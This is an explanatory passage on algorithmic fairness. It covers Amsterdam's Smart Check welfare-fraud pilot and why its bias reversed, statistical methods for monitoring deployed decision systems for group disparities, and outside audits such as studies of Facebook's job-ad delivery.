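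| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

After weighting, 51 percent of each group counts as worth investigating. Features that only distinguish one group from the other are then less useful for the model's predictions. The model can score a new application without the applicant's nationality. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions as these invented ones.

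The method evens out the labels in the training data but does not directly equalise wrong flags among future applicants. Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on such data is likely to discriminate less. The city had some warning that such corrections can disappoint. A study completed at the City of Amsterdam in 2020 concluded that formulas for making algorithms fairer "don't always deliver on their promises", according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from CBS, the Dutch statistics office.

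At first the correction seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. The gap between men and women remained, as the city did not try to correct it, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially.

Reweighting also widened the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. The rate for parents was already higher in the original model. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not compare applicants with and without children. Lighthouse Reports found the problem later, when officials ran its tests on the city's data and sent back the totals. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned before the pilot that reweighting by migration background could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone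 noticing. The result for parents supported his general point, although they are a different group.

### The pilot

The city was confident enough in its results to publish them in the Algorithm Register. *Researchworthiness*, its entry on the model, stated that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

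The pilot started in April or June 2023, depending on the account, ran until August, and covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to the register, one employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation. A second employee then investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. A wrong flag could therefore end with another look at the paperwork rather than a home visit.

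The reweighted model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first trial. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations rose, but each was about as likely to find something as under the old process.

A more favorable project overview from the City of Amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with the other account. If investigations increase and the same share is justified, the number of unjustified ones must also increase. The two accounts may be using different definitions or periods. They conflict less on bias, because a measured gap can exist in the pilot's data and still be too uncertain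 to prove that the model discriminates.

### Why the bias might have reversed

The most general explanation is *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases used to build or test a system and the cases it handles in use. Amsterdam's training data clearly differed from ordinary applications, since staff had labelled over half of it worth investigating. Applicants may also have changed over time. The trial used applications from 2021 and early 2022, during the pandemic, and people who lost work then may have had different finances from those who applied in 2023. Nobody has shown that this mattered. The city could check by comparing the 15 features in the two periods, without investigating anyone.

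The mismatch in the training data probably explains why the model flagged too many people. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that exactly half the training cases were worth investigating, and that a score of 0.56 really meant a 56 percent chance there. If only 7 percent of actual applicants are worth investigating and nothing else differs, the odds for someone with that score become

0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 ≈ 0.096

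or a chance of about 9 percent. A threshold that looked sensible in development would then send many harmless applications to investigators. Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes that the threshold was too low, because wrong flags far outnumbered missed cases, and notes that the city could easily have raised it.

A low threshold is a less convincing explanation for the reversed gaps, because it produces more wrong flags in every group. It could still contribute if one group had many scores just above 0.56. The city can test this by counting only the pilot's flags above 0.6, then 0.7, and seeing whether the gaps persist. Staff already checked all of those applications, so the test requires no new investigations.

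Overcorrection fits the nationality result well. The weights pushed the model toward flagging more Western applicants, and in the pilot it wrongly flagged too many Dutch ones. But the same weights had produced nearly equal results on the earlier data, so overcorrection explains the pilot result only if the applicants or the labels had changed. It also doesn't readily explain the result for women. The city never reweighted by gender, and men still had more wrong flags after the correction. Reweighting by nationality can affect men and women differently, but something else must also have changed between the earlier data and the pilot.

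The labels may also explain the apparent bias. The city admitted that deciding what was "investigation worthy" involved subjective judgement. A flag counts as wrong when an employee clears the applicant, so if staff cleared Dutch women more readily than others with similar paperwork, the model would appear biased against Dutch women. The caseworkers' own wrong flags had also fallen more often on women and Dutch nationals, which makes this explanation more plausible. To distinguish a biased model from biased checking, the city could ask two employees to judge the same applications without seeing the applicant's name, sex or nationality.

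Chance could also account for part of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applications came from men and half from women. If the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a rate 22 percent higher, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 16 percent of the time. If it wrongly flagged 30 percent of the men and 36.6 percent of the women, which is also 22 percent higher, that probability would be about 0.5 percent. The 22 percent figure is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying shares. The encouraging results after reweighting are uncertain too, since a modest sample can also hide a gap.

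The evidence supports the view that the low threshold caused the excessive flagging, and makes it unlikely that overcorrection explains everything. It is not enough to distinguish the effects of a change in applicants from those of subjective labels or chance. A second trial of the reweighted model on new applications, with no consequences for applicants, might have caught the reversal before it affected anyone. The published accounts describe no such trial.

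### The missing comparison group

According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. But the Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed each application at the same time. This may refer to the employees who checked the flagged applications. Their judgements would not be a substitute for the old screening, because they reviewed applications the model had selected and knew it had flagged them.

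Without a comparison group, the city could tell that Smart Check wrongly flagged more women than men, but not whether caseworkers would have done the same with those applicants. Results from earlier years are unreliable for this comparison if the applicants have changed.

The usual solution is to randomly assign half the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, then have staff check every flagged case without knowing which method flagged it. If both methods wrongly flagged more women, the city should suspect the labels or the mix of applicants. If only the model did, it would be the likely cause. Randomisation would also have exposed only half as many people to an unproven system. But each half would contain only about 800 applications, so the city would need a longer pilot to detect a moderate difference.

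Comparing the people each method flagged still leaves out those whom neither flagged. Checking a small random sample of them would show how many problem cases each method misses, and in which groups. These people would be checked only for research, so the checks should have no consequences for them and should avoid intrusive steps such as home visits.

### Was this a success?

In late November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say "this is not discriminating". He and others on the team wanted perhaps 12 more months to refine the model. In April 2024 the city council agreed to end the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte, a consultancy.

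There is a strong case that the city tested the model properly. It set out in advance what the model had to achieve, found that it fell short, and abandoned it after a few months instead of extending it to every future applicant. The city also gave outsiders the model and enough data to find faults that its own staff had missed. Many organisations would have stopped at the reassuring results on earlier data and never discovered the reversal.

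Critics argue that the city should never have reached a pilot. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, asked it to stop in March 2022. The council argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so the intrusion on everyone else was disproportionate. The city removed some variables, including age, but carried on. It then became more confident than its successful bias tests justified. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) argues that measurements and technical fixes are never enough to detect and prevent discrimination, because the risk also depends on what happens to the people selected and whether they can effectively object.

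The pilot worked as a safeguard because it showed that the model was not ready, which the earlier stages had failed to do. It was a poor experiment, though, because its design left the city unable to explain the bias or compare it with the alternative. Stopping was still reasonable because, even if the gaps were partly due to chance, the model had not reduced investigations and so offered little benefit to justify the risk of discrimination.

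The decision returned all applications to caseworkers, whose screening the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

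## Monitoring a system after release

If Amsterdam had adopted Smart Check after a successful pilot, the model could still have become unfair later. Applicants change, staff change how they use a score, and developers retrain models, so an organisation has to keep measuring a system's output for as long as it uses the system. The main example here is a hypothetical lender that receives 1,000 applications a week, 500 from each of two groups. Its model approves about half of the applications.

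### How a monitor works

The lender first needs a log. Each entry should include an ID for the application, the date, the version of the model, the score, the decision and any change staff made to it. The ID is needed to link information about one person that arrives at different times. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up log for COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending. One entry records that a defendant received a low score on 2 January 2013, and another that the same defendant reoffended the next day. The monitor uses the ID to join the two entries into one case.

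The lender then records each person's group, using their answer on the application form or, if there isn't one, an estimate based on their name and address. The model doesn't need this information, so the lender can keep it in a separate file.

Next, the lender chooses a measure and a time window. Approval rates are available immediately, but error rates can't be calculated until borrowers repay or default. With a one-week window, chance alone makes the gap between the two groups' approval rates vary with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A three-month window gives a steadier figure, but a gap that begins halfway through the window will appear at only half its true size.

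The monitor should track each group's rate as well as the gap between groups, because the gap can close while the rates rise sharply in every group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a correction that sets different cutoffs for different groups. On records from the loan company Lending Club, one model had predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. The correction brought that ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4 percent to about 40 percent in every income quarter, when only 20 percent defaulted.

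The lender also needs a rule for raising an alarm. *Bias drift for models in production*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a monitor that checks a model at regular intervals, such as every two days. It compares a measure such as the gap in approval rates with an allowed range, perhaps 10 percentage points either way. Because two days of data can be unrepresentative, the monitor calculates a confidence interval and raises an alarm only if the whole interval lies outside the range. This prevents many false alarms but also delays real ones. If a two-day window contains 200 people from each group, the interval extends nearly 10 points in each direction, so the measured gap must reach almost 20 points to trigger an alarm. A true gap of 15 points would do so in only about one window in six.

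Finally, the lender should decide in advance who will investigate an alarm, who can suspend the model and how staff will process applications in the meantime. These decisions are difficult even in medicine, where monitoring is more established. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists as an open question whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool.

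### False alarms from repeated tests

Suppose the lender tests the gap every week at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the model treats both groups alike and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

or 93 percent. The lender should expect two or three false alarms a year. With daily tests, false alarms are almost certain, as *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out. Staff who investigate several and find nothing may start to ignore them.

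Testing all the data collected so far, instead of one week's data at a time, lowers the chance of a false alarm in the first year to about one in three, because successive tests share most of their data. But that chance keeps rising for as long as the lender continues to test.

The lender could divide the 5 percent by 52, as a tester might when examining 52 subgroups. The measured gap would have to exceed about 10 points, instead of 6, to set off an alarm. A true gap of 5 points would go unnoticed for about 23 weeks on average, instead of three. This correction also requires the lender to know how many tests it will run, which is hard for a system with no planned end date.

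### Adding up small gaps

A weekly test discards what earlier weeks showed. Five consecutive weeks with a gap of 5 points are much stronger evidence than one, but a test that considers each week separately treats them as five unremarkable results. A *cumulative-sum monitor*, or CUSUM, adds them up:

*S*₍today₎ = max(0, *S*₍last week₎ + gap − allowance)

The allowance is the gap the lender will tolerate, and the sum never falls below zero. With an allowance of 3 points and an alarm above 6, a steady gap of 5 points produces the following results.

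| Week | Gap | Gap minus allowance | Running sum | CUSUM alarm (above 6) | Weekly alarm (above 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | no | no |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | no | no |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 | no | no |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 | yes | no |

The weekly alarm, set at 7 points, would never go off, however long the gap lasted. A sudden gap of 10 points would set off both alarms in the first week. A steady gap of 3 points or less never sets off the CUSUM, so choosing the allowance partly means judging how much inequality is acceptable. The lender also needs a second sum to detect gaps in the opposite direction.

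Measured gaps fluctuate from week to week, so the weekly alarm performs better in practice than in the table. With 500 applicants from each group every week, chance will sometimes push a 5-point gap above 7 points, and both alarms take about four weeks on average to sound. The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms, roughly one every three years by a standard approximation, compared with one every year and a half for the weekly alarm. If the lender had 2,000 applicants from each group every week, the CUSUM would still take about four weeks to detect the gap, while the weekly alarm would take about ten.

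These figures depend on the lender's data, so a threshold that works for one organisation may not work for another. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a CUSUM on simulated patients across 16 diseases. How often it raised false alarms or missed shifts depended far more on the random set of patients than on the disease. The lender can check its threshold for false alarms by shuffling the group labels among each week's past applicants, so that only chance gaps remain, and counting how often the monitor raises an alarm.

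Narla tried a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test on stored data from eight evaluations in fields ranging from criminal justice to education. The test added up the amounts by which the gap exceeded 11 points and raised an alarm when the total passed 10. Narla then simulated a shift in which each corrected model moved 60 percent of the way back to its original gap. Of 21 combinations of model and dataset, nine set off the alarm almost immediately because the correction had never brought the gap below 10 points. Another five set it off seven or eight steps into the shift, and seven never did. In one of those seven, the gap rose from 1 point to about 13, but the simulation ended before the total reached the alarm level.

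Some of the nine immediate alarms are questionable because Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups regardless of group size. In six of the nine, a group with fewer than 30 people determined the result. When Narla left such groups out, one model's gap was 7.8 points, which would have met the standard. Another's was 11.4, which would still have exceeded the standard but taken about 25 steps to set off the alarm. A lender that monitors many groups should therefore set a minimum group size for comparisons and combine several weeks of data for groups below it.

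### Bounds that hold at every moment

A CUSUM makes false alarms rarer, but over a long enough period one will still occur. Other methods limit the chance of ever getting a false alarm, no matter how often the lender checks.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) uses coin tosses to explain monitoring. Each decision a lender makes about a member of a group is a toss, heads for an approval and tails for a rejection, and the monitor estimates the coin's probability of heads. A *pointwise* monitor produces an interval that has, say, a 95 percent chance of containing the true probability at any given moment, but if the lender keeps checking forever, some interval will almost certainly be wrong. With a *uniform* monitor, there is a 95 percent chance that every interval is right, however long the lender keeps checking.

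For a coin that never changes, Cano and colleagues give these margins of error after *t* tosses, where *δ* is the permitted chance of error:

pointwise: √( ln(2/*δ*) / (2*t*) )

uniform: √( 1.1 × (2 ln(π ln *t* / √6) + ln(2/*δ*)) / *t* )

With *δ* set at 5 percent, the margins in percentage points are:

| Decisions | Pointwise | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 28.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
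| 100,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The uniform margin is a little more than twice as wide. To compare two groups, the monitor can calculate a margin for each, allowing each half of the error, and add the two margins. The lender would then need about 16,600 decisions per group to establish a 5-point gap, which would take 33 weeks, compared with four for the CUSUM.

Another method can detect the gap much sooner. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) describes a gambler who doubts that a system is fair and bets on its results. Suppose she starts with $1, and the lender's applicants arrive in pairs, one from each group. Before each pair, she bets a tenth of her money, at even odds, that the lender will approve the applicant from group A and reject the one from group B. If the reverse happens, she loses the stake, and if both get the same result, she keeps it. When the two approval rates are equal, the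 bets are fair and she should break even on average. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5 percent, since otherwise she could make an average profit by stopping there. The lender can therefore raise an alarm when she reaches $20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent however long the monitoring lasts.

If the true approval rates are 50 and 45 percent, she will need about 1,200 pairs, or less than three weeks of applications. This is optimistic, because a stake of one tenth is the best for that gap, and a real monitor would have to estimate the best stake from the data.

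Both methods work less well when a system starts out fair and later becomes unfair. After a fair year, the gambler would have lost nearly all her money and take a very long time to recover. The coin-toss monitor averages over the whole history, so a 5-point gap that began after a fair year would average only 2.5 points a year later. The lender can start a new monitor at regular intervals, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

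The guarantees also rest on assumptions about the data. Cano and colleagues give the example of a process that rarely switches between two coins, one with a 90 percent chance of heads and the other with a 10 percent chance. Heads and tails even out over time, but a monitor designed for a single coin would report bias with high confidence during the first long streak of heads. A lender could have the same problem if applications arrived in batches, such as a month of customers from one housing development. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested an always-valid monitor on five forecasting data streams. It kept raising alarms because the data did not satisfy its assumptions. Their study wasn't about discrimination, but consecutive decisions about people can also depend on each other.

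### Tools and the evidence for them

Baumeister and colleagues wrote their monitors in RTLola, a language that researchers also use to monitor unmanned aircraft. The user describes the incoming events, the rates to calculate and the condition for an alarm, and the monitor updates its figures as each event arrives. To prevent false alarms in the first weeks, it blends each rate with an initial guess:

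estimate = (cases flagged + guess × weight) / (all cases + weight)

Suppose the guess is 50 percent and the weight is 100. If a system flags six of the first ten people in one group and two of the first ten in another, the raw gap is 40 points but the blended gap is less than 4. If those rates hold for the first 1,000 people in each group, the blended gap grows to 36 points.

In a simulation of an employer that hired 50 percent of men and 20 percent of women, a very large gap, the monitor raised alarms continuously from about the 85th step. It raised none for a fair employer. The results were less reassuring in a simulation of university seminars, where, at one of the settings tried, even a procedure designed to give each sex the same acceptance rate set off 1,031 alarms across 2,000 simulated rounds of 100 applicants each.

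*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier tool that the team built later. The tool plots the rates as they change, and it shortens the instructions for one COMPAS monitor from 30 lines to 13. The researchers also used it on a European Union database in which large platforms must explain their moderation decisions. In December 2025, Google Play made more than 90 percent of its decisions about English and Italian content automatically. For German content, the figure often fell below 80 percent but approached 100 percent at weekends.

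The researchers suggest that some languages may have too few fluent moderators. The weekend pattern could also mean that moderators of German content work from Monday to Friday. Language can be a proxy for national origin, but an automated decision isn't necessarily worse than a human one, so someone still has to investigate the difference the monitor detected.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) tested prototype monitors on standard lending and college admission examples. Each update took less than a millisecond, so computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle.

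None of these results comes from a monitor that ran on a working system and changed how somebody used it. RTLola was tested on simulations and replayed COMPAS records, FairMon on the same records and a month of past moderation decisions, and Narla's CUSUM on stored datasets with an artificial shift. Customers do run Amazon's monitor on live systems, but AWS's description gives no figures for how often it catches a real disparity or raises a false alarm.

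Amazon closed that monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source software instead. With it, users calculate selection and error rates for each group, set their own limits and receive a message when a gap exceeds its limit. This gives them more control, but anyone who simply sets a limit and checks the gap against it every day will have the repeated-testing problem.

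### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A monitor can't measure error rates until outcomes are known. For COMPAS, nobody counts as a false positive until two years have passed without a new offence. When Baumeister and colleagues replayed the Florida records, the monitor could not assess false positives for the first two years, then detected the racial gap within a month. They argue that this delay matters little for a tool that courts use for much longer. But the records cover defendants scored in 2013 and 2014, so the courts had already scored everyone in them by the time the monitor detected the gap.

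Counting only the outcomes known so far gives a skewed picture, because bad outcomes tend to arrive first. A borrower can default in the third month but counts as having repaid only after years of payments. The lender should assess all borrowers after the same length of time, or use an earlier signal as a proxy, such as a missed payment in the first three months. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) studies such proxies. A proxy can itself be biased, as medical cost was when used as a measure of illness, so the lender should check it against final outcomes once they arrive. Until then, the lender can monitor approval rates.

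Some outcomes are never observed. A lender learns whether applicants would repay only if it lends to them, but Cano and colleagues note that standard research on loans assumes it eventually learns this about every applicant, whatever it decided.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Approved | 700 | 400 |
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 360 |
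| Rejected but would have repaid | 170 | 440 |

The lender has turned away 21 percent of the reliable applicants in group A and 55 percent of those in group B. Monitoring repayment would miss this difference, because 90 percent of approved borrowers in each group repay and the model therefore appears to work equally well for both. The approval rates do differ, at 70 percent for group A and 40 percent for group B, but the lender could say that group B contains fewer reliable borrowers, and nobody could confirm or refute that from its records.

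To find out, the lender could approve 100 randomly chosen applicants from each group whom it would otherwise have rejected. About 57 in group A and 73 in group B would repay, which suggests that applicants in group B have to meet a higher standard to be approved. About 70 of the 200 borrowers would default, which would harm them as well as the lender. The lender could reduce the number of defaults by choosing only applicants just below the cutoff, but it would then learn nothing about the other rejected applicants.

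### People missing from the data

A gap can appear to close because of a change in who is counted. Suppose the lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B. It then redesigns its form, and 200 of the rejected applicants in group B no longer state their group. The recorded approval rate for group B becomes 400 out of 800, or 50 percent, which matches group A's rate even though the lender's decisions haven't changed. The lender should track the share of applicants who state their group, separately for those it approves and those it rejects.

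Discouraging people from applying has the same effect. If 200 people in group B hear that the lender will probably refuse them and don't apply, the approval rate again rises to 50 percent. The monitor would show an improvement, although the model is just as strict and fewer people apply. A monitor should track the number of applications from each group, and the lender should compare it now and then with the number of people who might reasonably want a loan.

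Groups can also be admitted at equal rates when one has to put in more effort than another. Henzinger and colleagues describe a college that publishes the cutoff for its entrance exam. Students can pay for private lessons to reach the cutoff, and those further below it have to spend more. The researchers' monitor estimates this cost for qualified students.

### When decisions affect later data

A system's decisions can affect the data that developers and testers later use to retrain and check it. Mistakes against a group can then last longer than mistakes in its favour. If the lender's model overestimates how reliably a group repays, it approves too many people, some default, and retraining corrects the estimate. If it underestimates the group badly enough to reject everyone, the lender gets no new repayment data from that group, so the estimate never improves. The random approvals described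 above would also help here by supplying the missing data.

Retraining can change the gaps between groups even when it improves overall accuracy. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used records of 1.74 million operations on US veterans to study models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery. They trained the models on data from 2013 and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, with and without updates. An automatic test triggered an update when predictions became less accurate for patients as a whole. This happened twice for the death model and six times for the readmission model.

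Gaps between Black and white patients and between women and men changed over time in both versions. When the gaps had been stable, an update could widen them, narrow them or leave them unchanged. When they had been drifting, some updates restored fairness and others made it worse. An organisation would miss these changes if it tested a model only at its first release, or if it relied on overall accuracy to guide updates. The study used past records, so it does not show whether the changing gaps would have affected anyone's treatment.

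Estimates for women were also imprecise because women had only 7.6 percent of the operations in 2013. At the start, the share of pneumonia cases the model detected was 18 percentage points lower among women than among men, but the confidence interval ran from 1 to 34 points. With that much uncertainty, random variation could easily look like a real change in the gap in a quarterly check.

### Auditing a model that keeps changing

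An outside auditor has a harder task because the owner may replace the model during or after the audit, and a comprehensive audit can take months. Many methods assume that the model stays fixed, including the one in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), which reveals test cases one at a time and is designed to reach a verdict with as few as possible.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) allows the model to change. The auditor receives a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions, without knowing how that model works. The owner then announces what kind of model it may adopt next, for example a random forest in place of a simpler formula. The auditor must estimate the current gap in selection rates and find models of the new kind that would preserve it.

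This takes many more cases than auditing one fixed model, because a sample can misrepresent some of the candidate models by chance. If the owner will choose from a list of *N* models, the auditor wants an error below *ε*, and the permitted chance of failure is *δ*, a sufficient number of cases is roughly

(18 / *ε*²) × ln(8*N* / *δ*)

For 1,000 candidates, an error of 5 percentage points and a 5 percent chance of failure, this comes to about 86,000 cases. A million candidates would require about 136,000, so a longer list adds relatively little. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of cases. Measuring one fixed model's gap to within 5 points takes only about 770 decisions from each group. The 86,000 cases are enough even in the worst case, and an actual audit might need far fewer.

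Most kinds of model include infinitely many candidates, so Ajarra and Basu replace the length of the list with a measure they call the *SP dimension* (SP stands for statistical parity, or equal selection rates). It reflects how many different gaps the models can produce on a small set of people. For example, there are eight ways to accept or reject two women and one man, but only five different gaps between the women's and the man's acceptance rates. Accepting everyone and rejecting everyone both give a gap of zero. An auditor who cares only about the gap can ignore such differences, so the SP dimension is never larger than the dimension for learning the whole model.

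The number of cases needed grows at least in proportion to the SP dimension divided by *ε*². If the dimension is infinite, no number of cases is enough. An owner who reserves the right to adopt any model therefore cannot get a meaningful certificate for future models. In small experiments with 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was wrong by 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on student records.

The method relies on the owner to describe its future models truthfully, and it assumes that the people in the sample resemble those the new model will evaluate. It also looks for models that preserve the gap, so if the current model has a gap of 20 points, an update with the same gap qualifies. An auditor would still need a separate limit on how large the gap may be.

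Before a lender updates its own model, it can run the old and new versions on the same few thousand recent applications and compare the approval rates for each group. The comparison requires no data on loan outcomes, and it lets the lender reject an update that widens the gap between groups before using it to decide any applications.

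## What users, journalists and researchers find from outside

An organisation's monitoring covers only the groups and measures it chose. Outsiders are not limited to those, and they were the first to report many of the faults described so far. A newspaper found LinkedIn's prompts, and users found Twitter's crops and Google's "gorillas" label.

Outsiders find some problems that a company's own testers miss, partly because there are so many of them. Millions of people put their own names and photographs into a system, including combinations that no tester would think to try. They also recognise a result that insults or excludes them, whereas a tester from another group may not notice anything wrong. Company testers may be working to a deadline, while a reporter loses nothing if a product launches late. But a reporter wants a story and a campaign group wants a change in policy, so it is worth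 checking how they chose their test cases.

### From an example to a pattern

One example can prove that a system is capable of an output, which is enough for the most offensive outputs, but it can't show that the system treats one group worse than another. Suppose 100,000 people each test a cropping tool that favours neither group, using ten photographs that each show one white and one Black face. About 98 of them will see it choose the white face all ten times. If only those 98 post their results, the unbiased tool will look badly biased.

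To find out whether there is a pattern, an investigator first turns the example into a question that could be answered no, such as whether searches for women's names bring up men's names more often than the reverse. The investigator then chooses all the inputs before looking at any results, from a source unconnected with the complaint, such as an official list of common names. The inputs should include cases where the opposite bias would appear, such as the 100 men's names in the LinkedIn searches. Finally, the investigator reports every result but leaves the original example out of the count, since it prompted the test.

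### Methods and access

The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes an AI audit as a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals of that system" (Scheffler, 2026, *Opening AI's black box*). The definition used here is broader and includes a company's audit of its own product. What an outsider can learn depends on the kind of access available.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Main weaknesses |
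|---|---|---|
| Scripted queries, in which a program submits a prepared list of inputs | A public search box or similar interface | The site may block automated queries, and results can vary with location and search history |
| Test accounts, invented users who differ only in, say, stated sex | Many accounts that the platform accepts as real | New accounts lack a real user's history, and the platform may delete them |
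| Paid advertisements, to see who receives them | Money and an advertiser's account | The platform decides which facts about viewers to report |
| Donated data, in which volunteers share what they see | Volunteers and software to collect the data | Volunteers may be unlike other users, and their screens contain other people's information |
| Public-records requests | A law covering whoever holds the records | Private companies are usually exempt, and replies can be slow or incomplete |
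| Incident databases | Nothing beyond internet access | They contain only what somebody noticed and reported |

The cause of a disparity can be hard to identify from outside. In 2015 Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta published a study of Google's advertising that used simulated users. Those set to male saw an advertisement for a coaching service for highly paid executive jobs 1,852 times, while those set to female saw it 318 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the advertiser had asked for men, Google's software had learned to show the advertisement more to men, or other advertisers had outbid the service for space shown to women.

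Whether a records request succeeds depends on who holds the data. ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from a sheriff's office, which had to answer such requests, but a private employer using a similar score could have refused.

Companies can also stop a study by enforcing their terms of service, which often forbid automated queries and invented accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook cited its users' privacy, which is a genuine concern, but a company has a conflict of interest when it decides whether research that might embarrass it can continue.

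### Facebook's job advertisements

The most thorough outside investigation of a single system concerns how Facebook distributes job advertisements. An advertiser's *targeting* settings determine who can see an advertisement, and *delivery* is the platform's choice of who among those people actually sees it.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), ProPublica revealed in October 2016 that Facebook's targeting tools let advertisers of jobs and housing exclude people by traits such as gender and race. Facebook took two and a half years to remove the option. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development then alleged that Facebook's delivery software was excluding people from the audiences for housing advertisements without instruction from the advertiser.

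Researchers can separate the effect of an advertiser's targeting from that of the platform's delivery by buying advertisements for different jobs with the same targeting. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues did this in the US in 2019. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for jobs with taxi companies.

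Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people who see an ad but not their race, so the team used voter records, which in some US states include race. They gave Facebook a list of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, so they could work out viewers' race from Facebook's figures on where they lived. In another experiment, the researchers made the pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank square but software could still read the image. Delivery remained skewed, so Facebook's software was responding to the content of the picture and not just to how viewers reacted.

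Those results left open the possibility that the software was finding qualified people. A 2021 audit described by MIT Technology Review tested this by comparing jobs that require the same qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. More men than women deliver pizza for Domino's, and more women than men deliver groceries for Instacart. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to more men and the Instacart one to more women. The researchers found the same pattern for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for jobs selling cars and jewellery. They did not detect it on LinkedIn, although a test with only a handful of advertisements could miss a moderate skew. Qualifications can't explain the difference between the delivery advertisements on Facebook, but a difference in interest could.

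### Global Witness's tests

In April 2019, Facebook's public ad library indicated that only 3 percent of the people who had seen an ad for jobs at Facebook itself were 55 or older, although that age group made up nearly 20 percent of Facebook's UK users. The low figure could have resulted from the targeting Facebook chose as an employer, from its delivery software, or from both. So in 2021 Global Witness, a UK-based campaign group, bought its own ads for real UK vacancies and let Facebook choose who saw them.

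Global Witness later repeated the exercise in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK. According to its *New evidence of Facebook’s sexist algorithm* (2023), the group restricted the audience only to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. It chose a standard setting that has Facebook find the people most likely to click. The advertisements ran for two days at a time in France and the Netherlands, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Indian result below comes from the same source, and the Dutch figures come from Ekklesia.

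| Job | Country | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | UK (2021) | 96% men |
| Pilot | UK (2021) | 75% men |
| Psychologist | UK (2021) | 77% women |
| Nursery nurse | UK (2021) | 95% women |
| Chef | Netherlands (2023) | 79% men |
| Receptionist | Netherlands (2023) | 97% women |
| Psychologist | India (2023) | 39% women |

Across the six countries, men made up 90.9 percent of the audience for mechanics' jobs and women 78.6 percent of the audience for preschool teachers' jobs. Global Witness picked jobs with strong gender stereotypes, so these figures don't describe job advertisements in general. A percentage for one job can also mislead. Most Facebook users in India are men, so an audience that is 39 percent female may still contain more women than chance would produce. Comparing two jobs in the same country largely avoids this problem. In the UK, the share of women in the audience differed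 by about 90 points between mechanics' and nursery nurses' jobs.

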